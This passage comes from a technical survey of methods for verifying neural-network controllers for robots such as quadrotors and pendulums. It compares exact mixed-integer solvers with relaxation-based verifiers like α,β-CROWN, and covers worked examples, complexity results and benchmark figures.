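| Planar aircraft | 217 s | 1,935 s |

The MIP verifier is faster than α,β-CROWN on the pendulum, where startup takes up most of α,β-CROWN's runtime. On the two harder tasks, the MIP verifier is about 3.5 and 9 times slower.

Neither run in the last row proves the aircraft stable. Wu's method checks a box from −1 to 1 in each of the aircraft's six dimensions, leaving out a small cube around the goal. Yang and colleagues found that the released code instead left out every state in which *any* of the six numbers was within 0.1 of its goal value. That removes about 47% of the box, including all states in which the aircraft is almost level. They timed both verifiers on the same reduced region, so the speed comparison is fair. Wu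 later corrected the code, but Yang and colleagues report that the corrected version could not complete training on this task. Wu's claim to the first provably stable controller for it therefore looks unfounded.

Yang and colleagues then trained their own controllers, all with leaky ReLU units. Verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 39 seconds for path tracking and 1.1 hours for the planar quadrotor, whose controller has two layers of eight neurons. For the first two tasks, the certified region contains those of three rival methods, although the paper plots these regions without reporting their areas. Two of the rivals searched much smaller regions, so the comparison with Wu's method, which searched the same boxes, is more informative. The implication also certified a larger region than Wu's own condition when both were applied to the networks from Wu's method. Yang and colleagues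 did not run the 2021 method, so these results do not show which approach is faster on a quadrotor.

Yang and colleagues' most novel result is for robots that do not know their own state. A quadrotor must keep a constant height above the ground using six LiDAR beams with a range of 5 m. A second network, the *observer*, estimates the state from the readings. The query has eight dimensions, four for the true state and four for the estimation errors. Since the length of a beam depends on the cosine of the quadrotor's tilt, the readings are not piecewise linear, and an exact encoding like that of Sun and colleagues would not work. Verification took 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues believe that they are the first to certify a neural-network controller of this kind together with its observer. The box is small, however, allowing heights only within 10 cm of the target. They concede that dimension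 remains an obstacle and that eight is still moderate.

### Training with the verifier's bounds

A stable controller can still be hard to verify because the verifier's bounds on it are loose. Li and colleagues say that networks trained only on counterexamples often have this problem, and that such training usually needs a specially designed starting point. *Certified training* addresses the loose bounds by making the verifier's bound part of the training objective.

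The method divides the state box into smaller boxes and computes a lower bound on the property for each. A box adds to the loss only if its bound is negative. The bound is computed with matrix multiplications and similar operations, so ordinary software can differentiate it with respect to the network's weights. If training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, the method halves that box and continues. Li and colleagues report that, on the planar quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

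*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* applies the idea to controllers that know the state and to those that rely on an observer. With this approach, engineers who are free to choose the controller can choose one for which the rough bounds are good enough. Comparisons on fixed networks miss this advantage of relaxation.

Li and colleagues also extend the stability condition to disturbances such as gusts of wind. The disturbance becomes an additional input to the query, with a box of its own. Suppose the verifier proves that

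V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ν

for every state in the sublevel set and every permitted gust, and that x′ always lies in B. If V(x) is at most ρ, then V(x′) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1, gusts may therefore add up to a tenth of ρ at each step. The craft then stays in its region for as long as the wind blows, though it need not settle at the hover point.

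### Barriers without an exact solver

Barrier functions in continuous time require bounds on a network's gradient as well as its value. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of each layer's weights and activation slopes. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds each slope and then each product. For a leaky ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is always positive, c if it is always negative, and between c and 1 if it is unstable. The paper also encloses the plant between linear bounds, using its first-order Taylor expansion and a limit on the remainder.

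They verify a condition over the whole set where b is at least zero, whereas the exact methods check only its boundary. At each state in the set, some permitted input must keep b from falling faster than a fixed multiple of its own value. This means b is allowed to fall quickly far from the boundary, where it is large, but not at all where it is zero. Li and colleagues verify the same condition and note that the best input is always at a corner of the set of permitted inputs, because the inputs enter these plant models linearly. For a craft with two independently limited rotors, that leaves four inputs to compare.

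Both papers define barriers as continuously differentiable functions, which leaky ReLU networks are not. The range from c to 1 is still conservative at the corners. At the top of the diamond in the example of Zhang and colleagues, the slope of b in the direction of x₁ jumps from 1 to −1. A relaxation must cover every slope in between, including zero. With a slope of zero, the input has no effect on b, which then falls at a rate of 5, so a sound relaxation can't certify the diamond as safe. The drawback is that the range from c to 1 doesn't shrink while the neuron remains unstable, no matter how small the piece of state space is.

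Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes, because the barrier condition links several dimensions and cuts parallel to the axes are less effective. For each simplex, the method runs one linear test to prove the condition and another to refute it. If neither succeeds, it cuts the simplex across its longest edge.

The new method verified all six benchmark barriers. Two of them, with two layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for the SMT solver dReal. dReal timed out on two others, which the new method verified in 25 and 145 seconds. The slower of these has three layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The hardest benchmark took 36 minutes and more than three million simplices. The method ran on a modest graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

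These are large gains over dReal, but they don't show that relaxation outperforms exact methods for ReLU barriers. All the benchmark networks use tanh, which gave the largest safe sets, so Vertovec and colleagues consider a comparison with ReLU-based verifiers meaningless. Their software includes bounds for leaky ReLU units, but they report no results with them.

### Reachable sets fast enough for planning

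A robot can use bounds while it moves if they are quick enough to compute. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compute sets that enclose the states a robot might reach over the next few steps, given a bounded error in its estimate of the current state. They describe each set by a centre, a matrix and an interval for the remaining error. This description has a fixed size, which suits a GPU, whereas older tools use polynomials with a varying number of terms.

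The planner generates many candidate plans and favors those that achieve the task with small reachable sets. Shen and Chou tested it on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, including trials on real hardware, and on other systems with up to 72 dimensions. The guarantees extend only as far as the planner looks ahead, but in these tests it worked at a scale and speed that none of the exact methods described so far has come close to.

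Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that set-propagation methods typically scale to more dimensions but lose precision, while methods that encode the robot and the network as a combinatorial problem are more precise but take far more computation. Their approach draws on both. It encloses a nonlinear plant between piecewise-linear surfaces, which a mixed-integer program can represent, and combines forward reachable sets from the starting states with backward ones from the goal and the unsafe region.

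## Whether relaxation loses proofs that matter

Two leaky ReLU neurons are enough to make a relaxation miss a true statement. Write σ(y) for max(y, cy) and consider the function

f(y) = σ(y) − σ(−y) − (1 + c)y.

If y is positive, σ(y) = y and σ(−y) = −cy, so the terms cancel and f(y) = 0. They also cancel if y is negative, so f is zero everywhere.

Suppose c = 0.1, y lies between −1 and 1, and a verifier must prove that f is at most 0.1. It encloses each neuron in the triangle between its chord and its two linear pieces. At y = 0, where both neurons return 0, each triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.45. The relaxation does not link the two errors, so one neuron may return 0.45 while the other returns 0. The resulting bounds on f are −0.45 and 0.45, so the verifier returns "unknown". A single split at y = 0 proves the claim, because both neurons are stable in each half, which makes the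 relaxation exact.

This gap of 0.45 at zero is the excess (1 − c)u|l| / (u − l) that a fractional β allows in the MIP encoding. With the same bounds of −1 and 1, the gap is 0.5 for a plain ReLU and 0.25 for c = 0.5. It vanishes at c = 1, where the neuron is linear. A larger c therefore makes a controller easier to verify but brings it closer to a linear controller. The gap is at most (1 − c) times the smaller of |l| and u, so a neuron that only just changes sign within the box adds little error.

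### One neuron at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a neuron. A convex relaxation that encloses each neuron's graph separately therefore cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program built from these triangles. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including some that look quite different. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds possible under this limit.

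Their networks classify images of handwritten digits. The property is that the classification stays correct when every pixel changes by up to a given amount. For a network with two layers of 100 ReLU neurons, the verifiers proved this for the following shares of the test images:

| Training | Pixel change | MIP solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.9% |
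| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| With a relaxation's bounds | 0.1 | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

In the first two rows, the MIP solver sometimes reached its one-hour limit, so the relaxation may have lost more proofs than the table shows. In the last row, the relaxation lost proofs for only about 3% of the images. The loss depends heavily on how the network was trained, which supports the case for certified training. The numbers don't transfer to robots, because an image has hundreds of pixels, too many to split the input box effectively, whereas a planar quadrotor has six state variables.

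A relaxation can also get around the limit while still treating neurons separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates a neuron's output to each of its inputs instead of only to their weighted sum. In Anderson and colleagues' example, a ReLU neuron has input x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The inequality w ≤ 0.5x₂ rules out the false output of 0.25 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and unlike their cut, it needs no binary variable. Such inequalities substantially improved results in the 2020 paper's experiments, but they don't help with f, because each of its neurons has only one input.

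### Many neurons at a time

A relaxation that encloses both neurons of f together would solve the problem. Their outputs always satisfy the linear equation σ(y) − σ(−y) = (1 + c)y, so every point in the smallest convex set containing those outputs satisfies it too. This example does not show that enclosing enough neurons together would always give exact bounds.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it doesn't. They consider the tightest relaxation possible that works layer by layer, one that encloses all the neurons of a layer in the smallest convex set. A variant of their construction with leaky ReLU units shows how even this fails:

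1. The first layer turns a number x between −1 and 1 into w₁ = σ(x + 1) and w₂ = σ(x), with c = 0.1.
2. As x increases, the point (w₁, w₂) moves in a straight line from (0, −0.1) to (1, 0), and then in another from there to (2, 1).
3. Any convex set around this bent path contains the midpoint of its two ends, (1, 0.45), although the network never reaches that point.
4. The remaining layers compute k(|w₁ − 1| + |w₂ − 0.45|), which leaky ReLU units can do exactly. This is zero at the unreachable point and at least 0.45k on the path.

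The true minimum is 0.45k, but the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0. Since k can be any positive number, the error is unbounded. Rescaling the output doesn't remove the problem, because Mao and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the error can also be arbitrarily large relative to the true range. Their result for layer-by-layer relaxations covers every continuous activation that is not a polynomial, including the leaky ReLU.

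Enclosing several consecutive layers together does not always make the relaxation exact either. Mao and colleagues show this by adding layers that copy their input, until no group of layers enclosed together spans the whole network. Only a relaxation that encloses the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

These are worst cases, built to make relaxations fail. They rule out a convex relaxation that is exact for every network, but don't show how often relaxations fail on trained controllers.

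### Relaxing the products

Another family of relaxations starts from products. A leaky ReLU satisfies

w ≥ y, w ≥ cy and (w − y)(w − cy) = 0,

where the last equation means that w equals either y or cy. A *semidefinite program* (SDP) treats all the products of two variables as entries of a matrix. It doesn't require the entries to be actual products, only that the matrix is positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the variables comes out as zero or more. The resulting problem is convex.

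On the two-neuron example, the ordinary semidefinite relaxation is no better than the triangles and still allows f to reach 0.45. The *doubly non-negative* relaxation adds the requirement that products of non-negative quantities are themselves non-negative. To see what this achieves, define four quantities that are never negative:

- a₁ = σ(y) − y and b₁ = σ(y) − cy for one neuron,
- a₂ = σ(−y) + y and b₂ = σ(−y) + cy for the other.

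Then f = a₁ − b₂, and also f = b₁ − a₂. Multiplying these two expressions and using a₁b₁ = 0 and a₂b₂ = 0 gives

f² = −(a₁a₂ + b₁b₂).

The ordinary relaxation allows the products on the right to be negative. If we require them to be non-negative, f² cannot be positive, so f = 0 follows without any split.

*(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) tested this relaxation on plain ReLU networks with random weights. For networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, its bound matched the exact MIP solution in 95% of the queries. Ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper, while the bounds from this relaxation stayed within 0.0001 of the exact answer in most cases. Whether this holds for larger, trained networks is an open question.

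The SDP is hard to solve. A direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, which has about as many neurons as the stability query for the 3D quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the large matrix with the product of a thin matrix and its transpose. The smaller problem can have local optima, which are not valid bounds, so a further computation has to prove that the optimum is global. They currently do this by solving an SDP as large as the one they wanted to avoid.

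Deep networks also cause a numerical failure. SDP solvers work reliably only if the set of permitted matrices has an interior. In *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found that this interior shrinks as the network gets deeper and practically disappears at about ten layers. They solved a separate test problem that measures the interior, for image classifiers with 20 neurons per layer. With 512-bit arithmetic, the solver finished 98% of cases at eight layers, 18% at ten and none at 16.

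Robot controllers are usually shallower than this, but stability queries may not be. The planar quadrotor's query chains together the controller, the plant network and the Lyapunov network, for a total of seven hidden layers, or nine with the clamp. That is close to the depth at which the trouble began, although networks of a different kind may behave differently. Ueda and colleagues propose five changes to the relaxation that partly fix the problem, solving 88% of the cases that existing methods could not. They also found that the usual upper and lower bounds on each neuron made the results worse.

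### What splitting restores

A verifier that splits the problem after an inconclusive bound can recover lost proofs, but what this guarantees depends on what it splits.

A verifier can split on the sign of an unstable neuron, as a MIP solver does, which makes the neuron stable in both cases. If the whole query is piecewise linear, a network with n unstable neurons leaves at most 2ⁿ cases in which every neuron is stable, and a linear program solves each of them exactly. Splitting therefore reaches the correct answer after finitely many cases, no matter how loose the original relaxation was.

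A tighter relaxation can still greatly reduce splitting. Mao and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the maximum of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. Finding the exact bounds takes 2^(d−1) cases with a single-neuron relaxation, or 512 for ten numbers, but only one case with their layer-by-layer relaxation.

The other option is to split the box of states into smaller boxes. This also works when the plant model contains sines and products, which stay nonlinear even after the signs of the neurons are fixed. But a proof is guaranteed only if F is greater than some positive number m throughout the original box. The verifier then succeeds once the boxes are small enough for the relaxation error to drop below m. If the smallest value of F is exactly zero, the splitting may never end.

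The function f illustrates this too. Suppose y ranges from −1 to 0.8 and the verifier always cuts boxes in half. The first cut is at −0.1. The bound on f is 0.08 on the piece from −0.1 to 0.8 and exact on the other piece, which proves that f is at most 0.1. But the verifier can never prove that f is at most 0, because no sequence of halvings cuts at exactly y = 0. One piece always has zero in its interior, and its bound gets arbitrarily small but stays positive. Splitting on the sign of y proves the claim in one step.

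Relaxation can fail to prove a barrier condition at a corner of the barrier function, even when the condition holds with a margin, because the error in the gradient does not shrink as the box gets smaller.

### The goal state

The Lyapunov condition holds with equality at the goal, so it has no margin there. As the example of the craft with a single state showed, a MIP solver can in principle still return a maximum violation of 0, but a verifier that splits boxes can prove only a slightly weaker condition unless it happens to split them in the right places.

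In discrete time, the usual remedy is to allow a tolerance. In an example from Li and colleagues, the verifier proves that V(g(x)) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x) by less than 10⁻⁶. Dai and colleagues accept an error of about the same size from their MIP solver, so neither method proves convergence to the goal itself, and the exact solver's advantage there is mostly theoretical.

The tolerance does require very small boxes. For the single-state craft, an interval-arithmetic verifier has to halve the box about 20 times to bring the error below 10⁻⁶. That takes little computation with one state variable, but with six or twelve there are many more boxes around the goal at every scale.

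In continuous time, Li and colleagues instead exclude a neighbourhood of the goal. They choose two levels of V, a small ρ₁ and a larger ρ₂, and the verifier has to prove two conditions:

- V falls at a sufficient rate wherever it lies between ρ₁ and ρ₂.
- On the faces of the box, the state doesn't move outwards wherever V is at most ρ₂.

Every trajectory that starts in the box with V at most ρ₂ then enters the set where V is at most ρ₁ in finite time, and stays there. This would prove that a quadrotor ends up within, say, a centimetre of the hover point, but not that it comes to rest. Most missions don't need more than that, but the excluded set has to be small in every direction, unlike the one in Wu's original code, which covered nearly half the box.

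### Errors that build up from step to step

Relaxation errors can build up over a flight when computing reachable sets, but not when checking Lyapunov and barrier conditions, which involve only a single step or the rate of change at one instant. A simple method described by Li and colleagues encloses the possible states after each step in a box and uses that box as the starting set for the next. Each box contains some states that the robot cannot reach, and the method computes all later steps as if it could.

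The boxes alone can make the error grow, even without a neural network. Suppose each step rotates a robot's position and speed by 45 degrees about the goal and moves them 10% closer to it, as in a damped oscillation. A square of states that extends 1 unit to each side of the goal becomes a smaller, tilted square, but the upright box around it extends about 1.27 units to each side. After ten such steps, the box extends about 11 units, while the true set extends only 0.35. The box is then 32 times too wide, and a verifier might report a collision with an obstacle that the robot never comes near.

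A neural-network controller adds its own relaxation error at every step. Wider boxes lead to wider pre-activation bounds, which increase the relaxation gap of an unstable neuron. Salman and colleagues argue the same about deep and recurrent networks, where loose bounds in early layers loosen the later ones further.

Zhang and Xu measured the excess of a fast relaxation after only two steps and found it was more than three times the size of the exact set.

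A verifier can also avoid the intermediate boxes by treating several steps as one function of the starting state. In the rotation example, ten steps form one linear function, so linear bounds on it are exact. With a neural-network controller, however, the combined function contains a copy of the network for each step, so the number of unstable neurons grows with the number of steps.

### When an "unknown" matters

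Whether a lost proof matters depends on whether the mission needs it. For example, if an exact verifier certifies the sublevel set of a quadrotor's quadratic V up to ρ and a relaxation reaches only 0.9ρ, the relaxation's certified region is about 5% narrower in every direction and, in six dimensions, 27% smaller in volume. This loss makes no difference if the quadrotor always starts within a few centimetres of its hover point. Comparing certified volumes can therefore make a relaxation look worse than it is.

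A small loss matters more when the mission fixes the states that the proof must cover. If a robot has to pass through a narrow doorway, a proof that holds everywhere except in the doorway is useless. A quadrotor that has to recover from a strong gust needs a certified region that includes the states the gust may push it into. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues point out that closing the gap has direct operational value when it determines whether engineers can certify a safe system or must use a costly, conservative alternative. For a quadrotor, that alternative might be a slower backup controller or staying on the ground.

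The answer "unknown" also leaves engineers without a counterexample. They can't tell whether to repair the controller or improve the verifier, and they may spend weeks retraining a controller that was already safe. If they can change the controller, certified training may help, and Salman and colleagues note that even loose relaxations can be good enough for it. An inspector assessing a finished controller doesn't have this option.

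Relaxation without splitting loses proofs of this kind, as it did on the drone-hovering benchmark of Antal and colleagues. But with splitting, α,β-CROWN finished all four control tasks on which Yang and colleagues compared it with Wu's MIP verifier. Except on properties with no margin, a relaxation that keeps splitting loses a proof only when it runs out of time or memory, which also happens to exact solvers.

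## What exactness costs in computation

An exact solver must rule out every combination of neuron signs that could contain a counterexample, and each additional unstable neuron can double the number of combinations. Katz and colleagues report that before Reluplex appeared in 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex handled networks with 300 neurons. Any exact solver faces theoretical limits on the hardest networks, but robot controllers have an advantage over most networks because they have few inputs.

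### Networks that are hard for every exact solver

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. A counterexample is easy to check once found. But a verifier that always finished in *polynomial time*, meaning within a fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

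One of these problems is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formula consists of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose truth values for the variables so that every clause holds. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns such a formula into a verification query. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A statement such as "A" then has the value x, and "not A" has the value 1 − x. Each clause gets four ReLU neurons:

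- Three neurons, one for each statement in the clause, return ReLU(value − ½). The network multiplies their outputs by ⅔ and adds them.
- The fourth returns ReLU(average of the three values − ⅓), which the network subtracts.

If k of a clause's three statements are true, the first three neurons contribute k/3, and when k is at least 1, the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3. A clause that holds therefore contributes ⅓, and a clause that fails contributes 0. Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never give a larger output than the truth values they round to. The output can therefore reach m/3 only if some choice of truth values satisfies every clause, so verifying even a network with one hidden layer is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

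The leaky ReLU offers no escape. With σ(y) = max(y, cy), two leaky units reproduce a plain one:

ReLU(y) = (σ(y) + cσ(−y)) / (1 − c²).

If y is positive, the numerator is y − c²y, and if y is negative, it is cy − cy = 0. Replacing every neuron this way turns a ReLU network into a leaky ReLU network that computes the same function with the same number of layers and twice as many neurons. An exact verifier that was fast on every leaky ReLU network would therefore be fast on every ReLU network.

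The weights of these networks fit together precisely, whereas training produces irregular weights. Soltanalian shows that verification can remain hard even when a little random noise disturbs that precision. He lets an adversary choose the network, then adds independent, normally distributed noise to every weight and bias, clips the results to between −2 and 2, and rounds them. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every network the adversary might choose. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

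In each formula the proof uses, either some choice of truth values satisfies all the clauses, or every choice violates at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is still NP-hard. The network's largest output is 20m/60 for the first kind and at most 18m/60 for the second, and the query is whether the output can exceed 19m/60. To change the answer, the noise would have to shift the output by m/60, which happens with probability at most e^(−m/8) because the errors in so many weights mostly average out.

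Soltanalian's theorem, published as a technical report, leaves open whether trained networks are usually hard to verify and whether noise can help a particular verifier. It covers plain ReLU units but would probably extend to leaky ones, because the part of the proof that bounds the effect of the noise only requires that a neuron's output change no faster than its input. More importantly for robots, the network needs one input for every variable in the formula. Harder formulas therefore require more inputs, but a planar quadrotor has six state variables however large its controller is.

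### Counting pieces in a few dimensions

Sixty unstable neurons have 2⁶⁰ combinations of signs, about a million trillion. With few inputs, most of these combinations occur at no state. Take a single layer of 60 neurons and a pendulum, whose state consists of two numbers. Each neuron changes sign along a straight line in the plane of states. The first line cuts the plane into two pieces. The tenth crosses each of the nine earlier lines at most once, so it passes through at most ten pieces and adds at most ten. Sixty lines therefore make at most

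1 + (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 1,831 pieces.

In d dimensions, n neurons in one layer make at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For 60 neurons this gives:

| Numbers in the state | Example | Largest possible number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Inverted pendulum | 1,831 |
| 4 | Cart with a pole | 523,686 |
| 6 | Planar quadrotor | about 56 million |
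| 12 | 3D quadrotor | about 1.8 trillion |
| 60 or more | Image classifier | 2⁶⁰, about 1.2 million trillion |

The slope c does not affect this count, which depends only on where the neurons change sign. With many neurons, doubling their number multiplies the limit by about 4 for the pendulum, 64 for the planar quadrotor and 4,096 for the 3D quadrotor. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, more than the layer has neurons, so the dimension does not rule out any combination of signs. Image verification is still feasible because verifiers usually consider only small changes to one picture, so many neurons keep the same sign. A stability proof has to cover a large box of states, over which fewer neurons keep the same sign, but the box has few dimensions.

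When a MIP solver fixes a combination of signs that no state produces, the resulting linear program has no solution, so the solver automatically discards that case and every case that would have branched from it.

Ferlez and Shoukry's *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* bases a theorem on the same count. For a network with one hidden layer, a known algorithm lists all the linear pieces without trying all 2ⁿ combinations, and a linear program can then check each condition on the output for each piece. For a fixed property and fixed numbers of inputs and outputs, the total time is polynomial in the number of neurons. It is still exponential in the number of inputs, so the theorem does not contradict the hardness results. The method also works in a closed loop with a linear plant, where the linear programs can check that the next state stays in a given set.

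The theorem covers one other kind of network, the *two-level lattice*, which computes the minimum of each group of linear functions and then takes the largest of these minima. Any continuous piecewise-linear function can be written in this form, including a deep leaky ReLU controller. However, the lattice may need exponentially more neurons than the deep network it replaces, so a running time polynomial in the lattice's size may still be exponential in the deep network's size.

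Depth is a problem because each layer can cut up the pieces left by the one before. When the state has two numbers, every second-layer neuron changes sign along a straight line inside a first-layer piece, but the line bends wherever it enters another piece. A layer of 30 neurons makes at most 466 pieces, and a second such layer can cut each of these into 466 more, so the limit for the two layers is 217,156 pieces, compared with 1,831 for one layer of 60 neurons. With four numbers in the state, the limit for six layers of ten neurons is about 3 × 10¹⁵.

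Trained networks can stay far below such limits, as the collision-avoidance networks that Antal and colleagues tested did. But no theorem guarantees this for Dai and colleagues' planar quadrotor, whose stability query has seven hidden layers.

### Tighter bounds and longer horizons

A MIP solver's running time also depends on the pre-activation bounds. Sosnin and Tsay (2024) measured this in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, using ReLU controllers that imitate a model predictive controller (MPC). The plant is linear, with four state variables and two inputs. For each task, they used 100 controllers with six layers of ten neurons and 100 with a single layer of 60.

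One of the tasks was to find how far the state can move in a randomly chosen direction after four control steps. Since the plant is linear, the four steps amount to one network with 240 neurons, arranged in 24 hidden layers if the controller has six. All the runs used the same server with up to 32 threads, and the solver had an hour for each problem. For the six-layer controllers, the results were:

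| How the bounds were computed | Time for the bounds | Time to solve | Solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| Bound propagation with tuned slopes | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| Linear programs, big-M encoding | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Linear programs, tighter encoding | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| MIPs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the problems that the solver finished with every kind of bounds, so they leave out the hardest ones. On these easier problems, the solver was about 170 times faster with exact bounds than with interval bounds, but computing the exact bounds took 19 minutes. For a single direction, the tighter linear programs take the least total time, about six minutes. But the same bounds can be reused for every direction, so exact bounds take the least total time when there are four or more. The solver also finished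 all 100 problems only with exact bounds.

The differences are this large because loose bounds get looser with every step. A well-trained controller brings the state closer to its target, so the true ranges should shrink over time. In a three-step example, only the exact bounds shrank, while all the others grew exponentially. Relaxed reachable sets grow in the same way, which can make the proof fail, whereas loose bounds only make a MIP solver slower.

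Tuned bound propagation can in theory match the linear programs with the big-M encoding, but in this test it took seven times as long and gave looser bounds. Sosnin and Tsay explain that it converges slowly on deep problems and that a graphics processor makes little difference for networks this small. Its speed on large networks therefore does not show how it will perform on a chain of small ones.

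The single-layer controllers were much easier, which is consistent with their having far fewer pieces than the six-layer controllers. The solver finished all 100 problems with every type of bound. It averaged 63 seconds with bounds from interval arithmetic and 44 seconds with bounds from the big-M linear programs. Exact bounds reduced the average to 7.8 seconds but took 431 seconds to compute.

The other task did not fit this pattern. The solver looked for the largest difference between the network and the MPC controller, as in the first stability test of Schwan and colleagues. It finished between 63 and 73 of the 100 problems with six-layer networks, depending on the bounds, but only 19 to 25 of those with a single layer. Sosnin and Tsay think most of the difficulty comes from the encoding of the MPC controller, which plans nine steps ahead. Tighter bounds on the network do not simplify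 that encoding. They don't explain why the single-layer networks did worse. The number of pieces is therefore only a rough guide to solving time, especially when the query contains more than the network.

### Exact treatment of a few neurons

A verifier can also give binary variables to some of the unstable neurons and relax the others. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, call this *partial MILP* (mixed-integer linear programming). Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds to settle the easy queries. For the rest, it works through the network layer by layer and computes new bounds for each neuron with a small MILP, in which only the most important earlier neurons have binary variables. In fully connected networks, it gives binary variables to 48 neurons when computing bounds for the second layer, but only about 20 for the third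 and fewer for deeper layers, where each MILP is larger. The worst-case time is exponential only in the number of binary variables in each MILP.

To choose the neurons, the verifier solves the fully relaxed linear program once. It then compares each neuron's output in that solution with its true output for the same input, and scores the neuron by the estimated effect of the difference on the bound. For the toy controller, the relaxed program gave a maximum thrust correction of 1.175, at h = 1 and v = −0.5. At that point, y₁ = 0 and w₁ has the correct value of 0, so the first neuron scores zero. The second neuron has y₂ = 0.5, but the relaxation sets w₂ to 1.175 instead of 0.5, so its score is 0.675. Giving only the second neuron a binary variable lowers the bound from 1.175 to the exact maximum of 0.5, a reduction equal to its score. Liao and colleagues prove that a neuron's score is never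 less than the improvement from treating that neuron alone exactly, so giving a binary variable only to a neuron that scores zero would not improve the bound.

In one test on an image classifier with 16,634 neurons, an older rule needed 24 binary variables to reach the accuracy that this score achieved with four. On a smaller classifier, with five layers of 100 neurons, the verifiers proved that the classification stays correct under small pixel changes for the following shares of the test images:

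| Verifier | Time limit per image | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIP | 10,000 s | 40% | 6,100 s |
| Marabou 2.0, a successor to Reluplex | 10,000 s | 28% | 6,200 s |
| nnenum, which splits star sets | 10,000 s | 49% | 4,995 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 30 s | 35% | 19 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 s | 40% | 1,026 s |
| α,β-CROWN, then partial MILP | none stated | 77% | 46 s |

At most 90% of the images could have passed, because the network misclassifies the others or has known counterexamples for them. Treating every neuron exactly verified about half as many images as treating only a few exactly, and took over a hundred times as long. The full MIP is complete in theory, but this helps little if the solver rarely finishes. Giving α,β-CROWN more time hardly helped, since the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons it splits on.

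Across six hard image networks, α,β-CROWN left between 20% and 58% of the images undecided after 2,000 seconds, while the combined method left between 8% and 15%. Both ran on the same machine, but α,β-CROWN used its GPUs and partial MILP used 20 CPU threads, so the times are only roughly comparable. The benefit may be smaller for controllers, because α,β-CROWN can also make progress on them by splitting the box of states.

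Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proposes a similar division of labour. The verifier tightens a linear relaxation as far as it can and treats selected neurons exactly only when the relaxation is inconclusive. If a combination of signs is impossible, the verifier records it and skips it in other branches. Each discarded case comes with a certificate, a list of non-negative numbers by which to multiply the case's inequalities. If the multiplied inequalities add up to a contradiction, such as 0 < 0 or 0 ≤ −1, no state can satisfy them all. A small independent program can check the sum with exact fractions, so nobody would have to trust the solver's rounding. Gokavarapu proves the design sound and outlines experiments to measure how much work it saves.

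### Competitions on common hardware

In the 2025 neural-network verification competition, most of the leading tools also began with a relaxation. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, the tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose between a graphics processor and a larger number of ordinary processors. The first six places were:

| Place | Tool | Method |
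|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation and splitting, with a MIP for smaller networks |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with relaxed bounds, which learns from failed branches |
| 3 | PyRAT | Relaxed sets, with splitting on inputs or neurons |
| 4 | CORA | Relaxed sets, with splitting on inputs and neurons together |
| 5 | NNV | Relaxed star sets first, exact star sets last |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets at several levels of relaxation |

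None of the six relies on an exact encoding alone, but several are complete for ReLU networks if they have enough time, because they keep splitting or switch to exact sets at the end. So the competition compares ways of combining exact and relaxed verification more than it compares one with the other.

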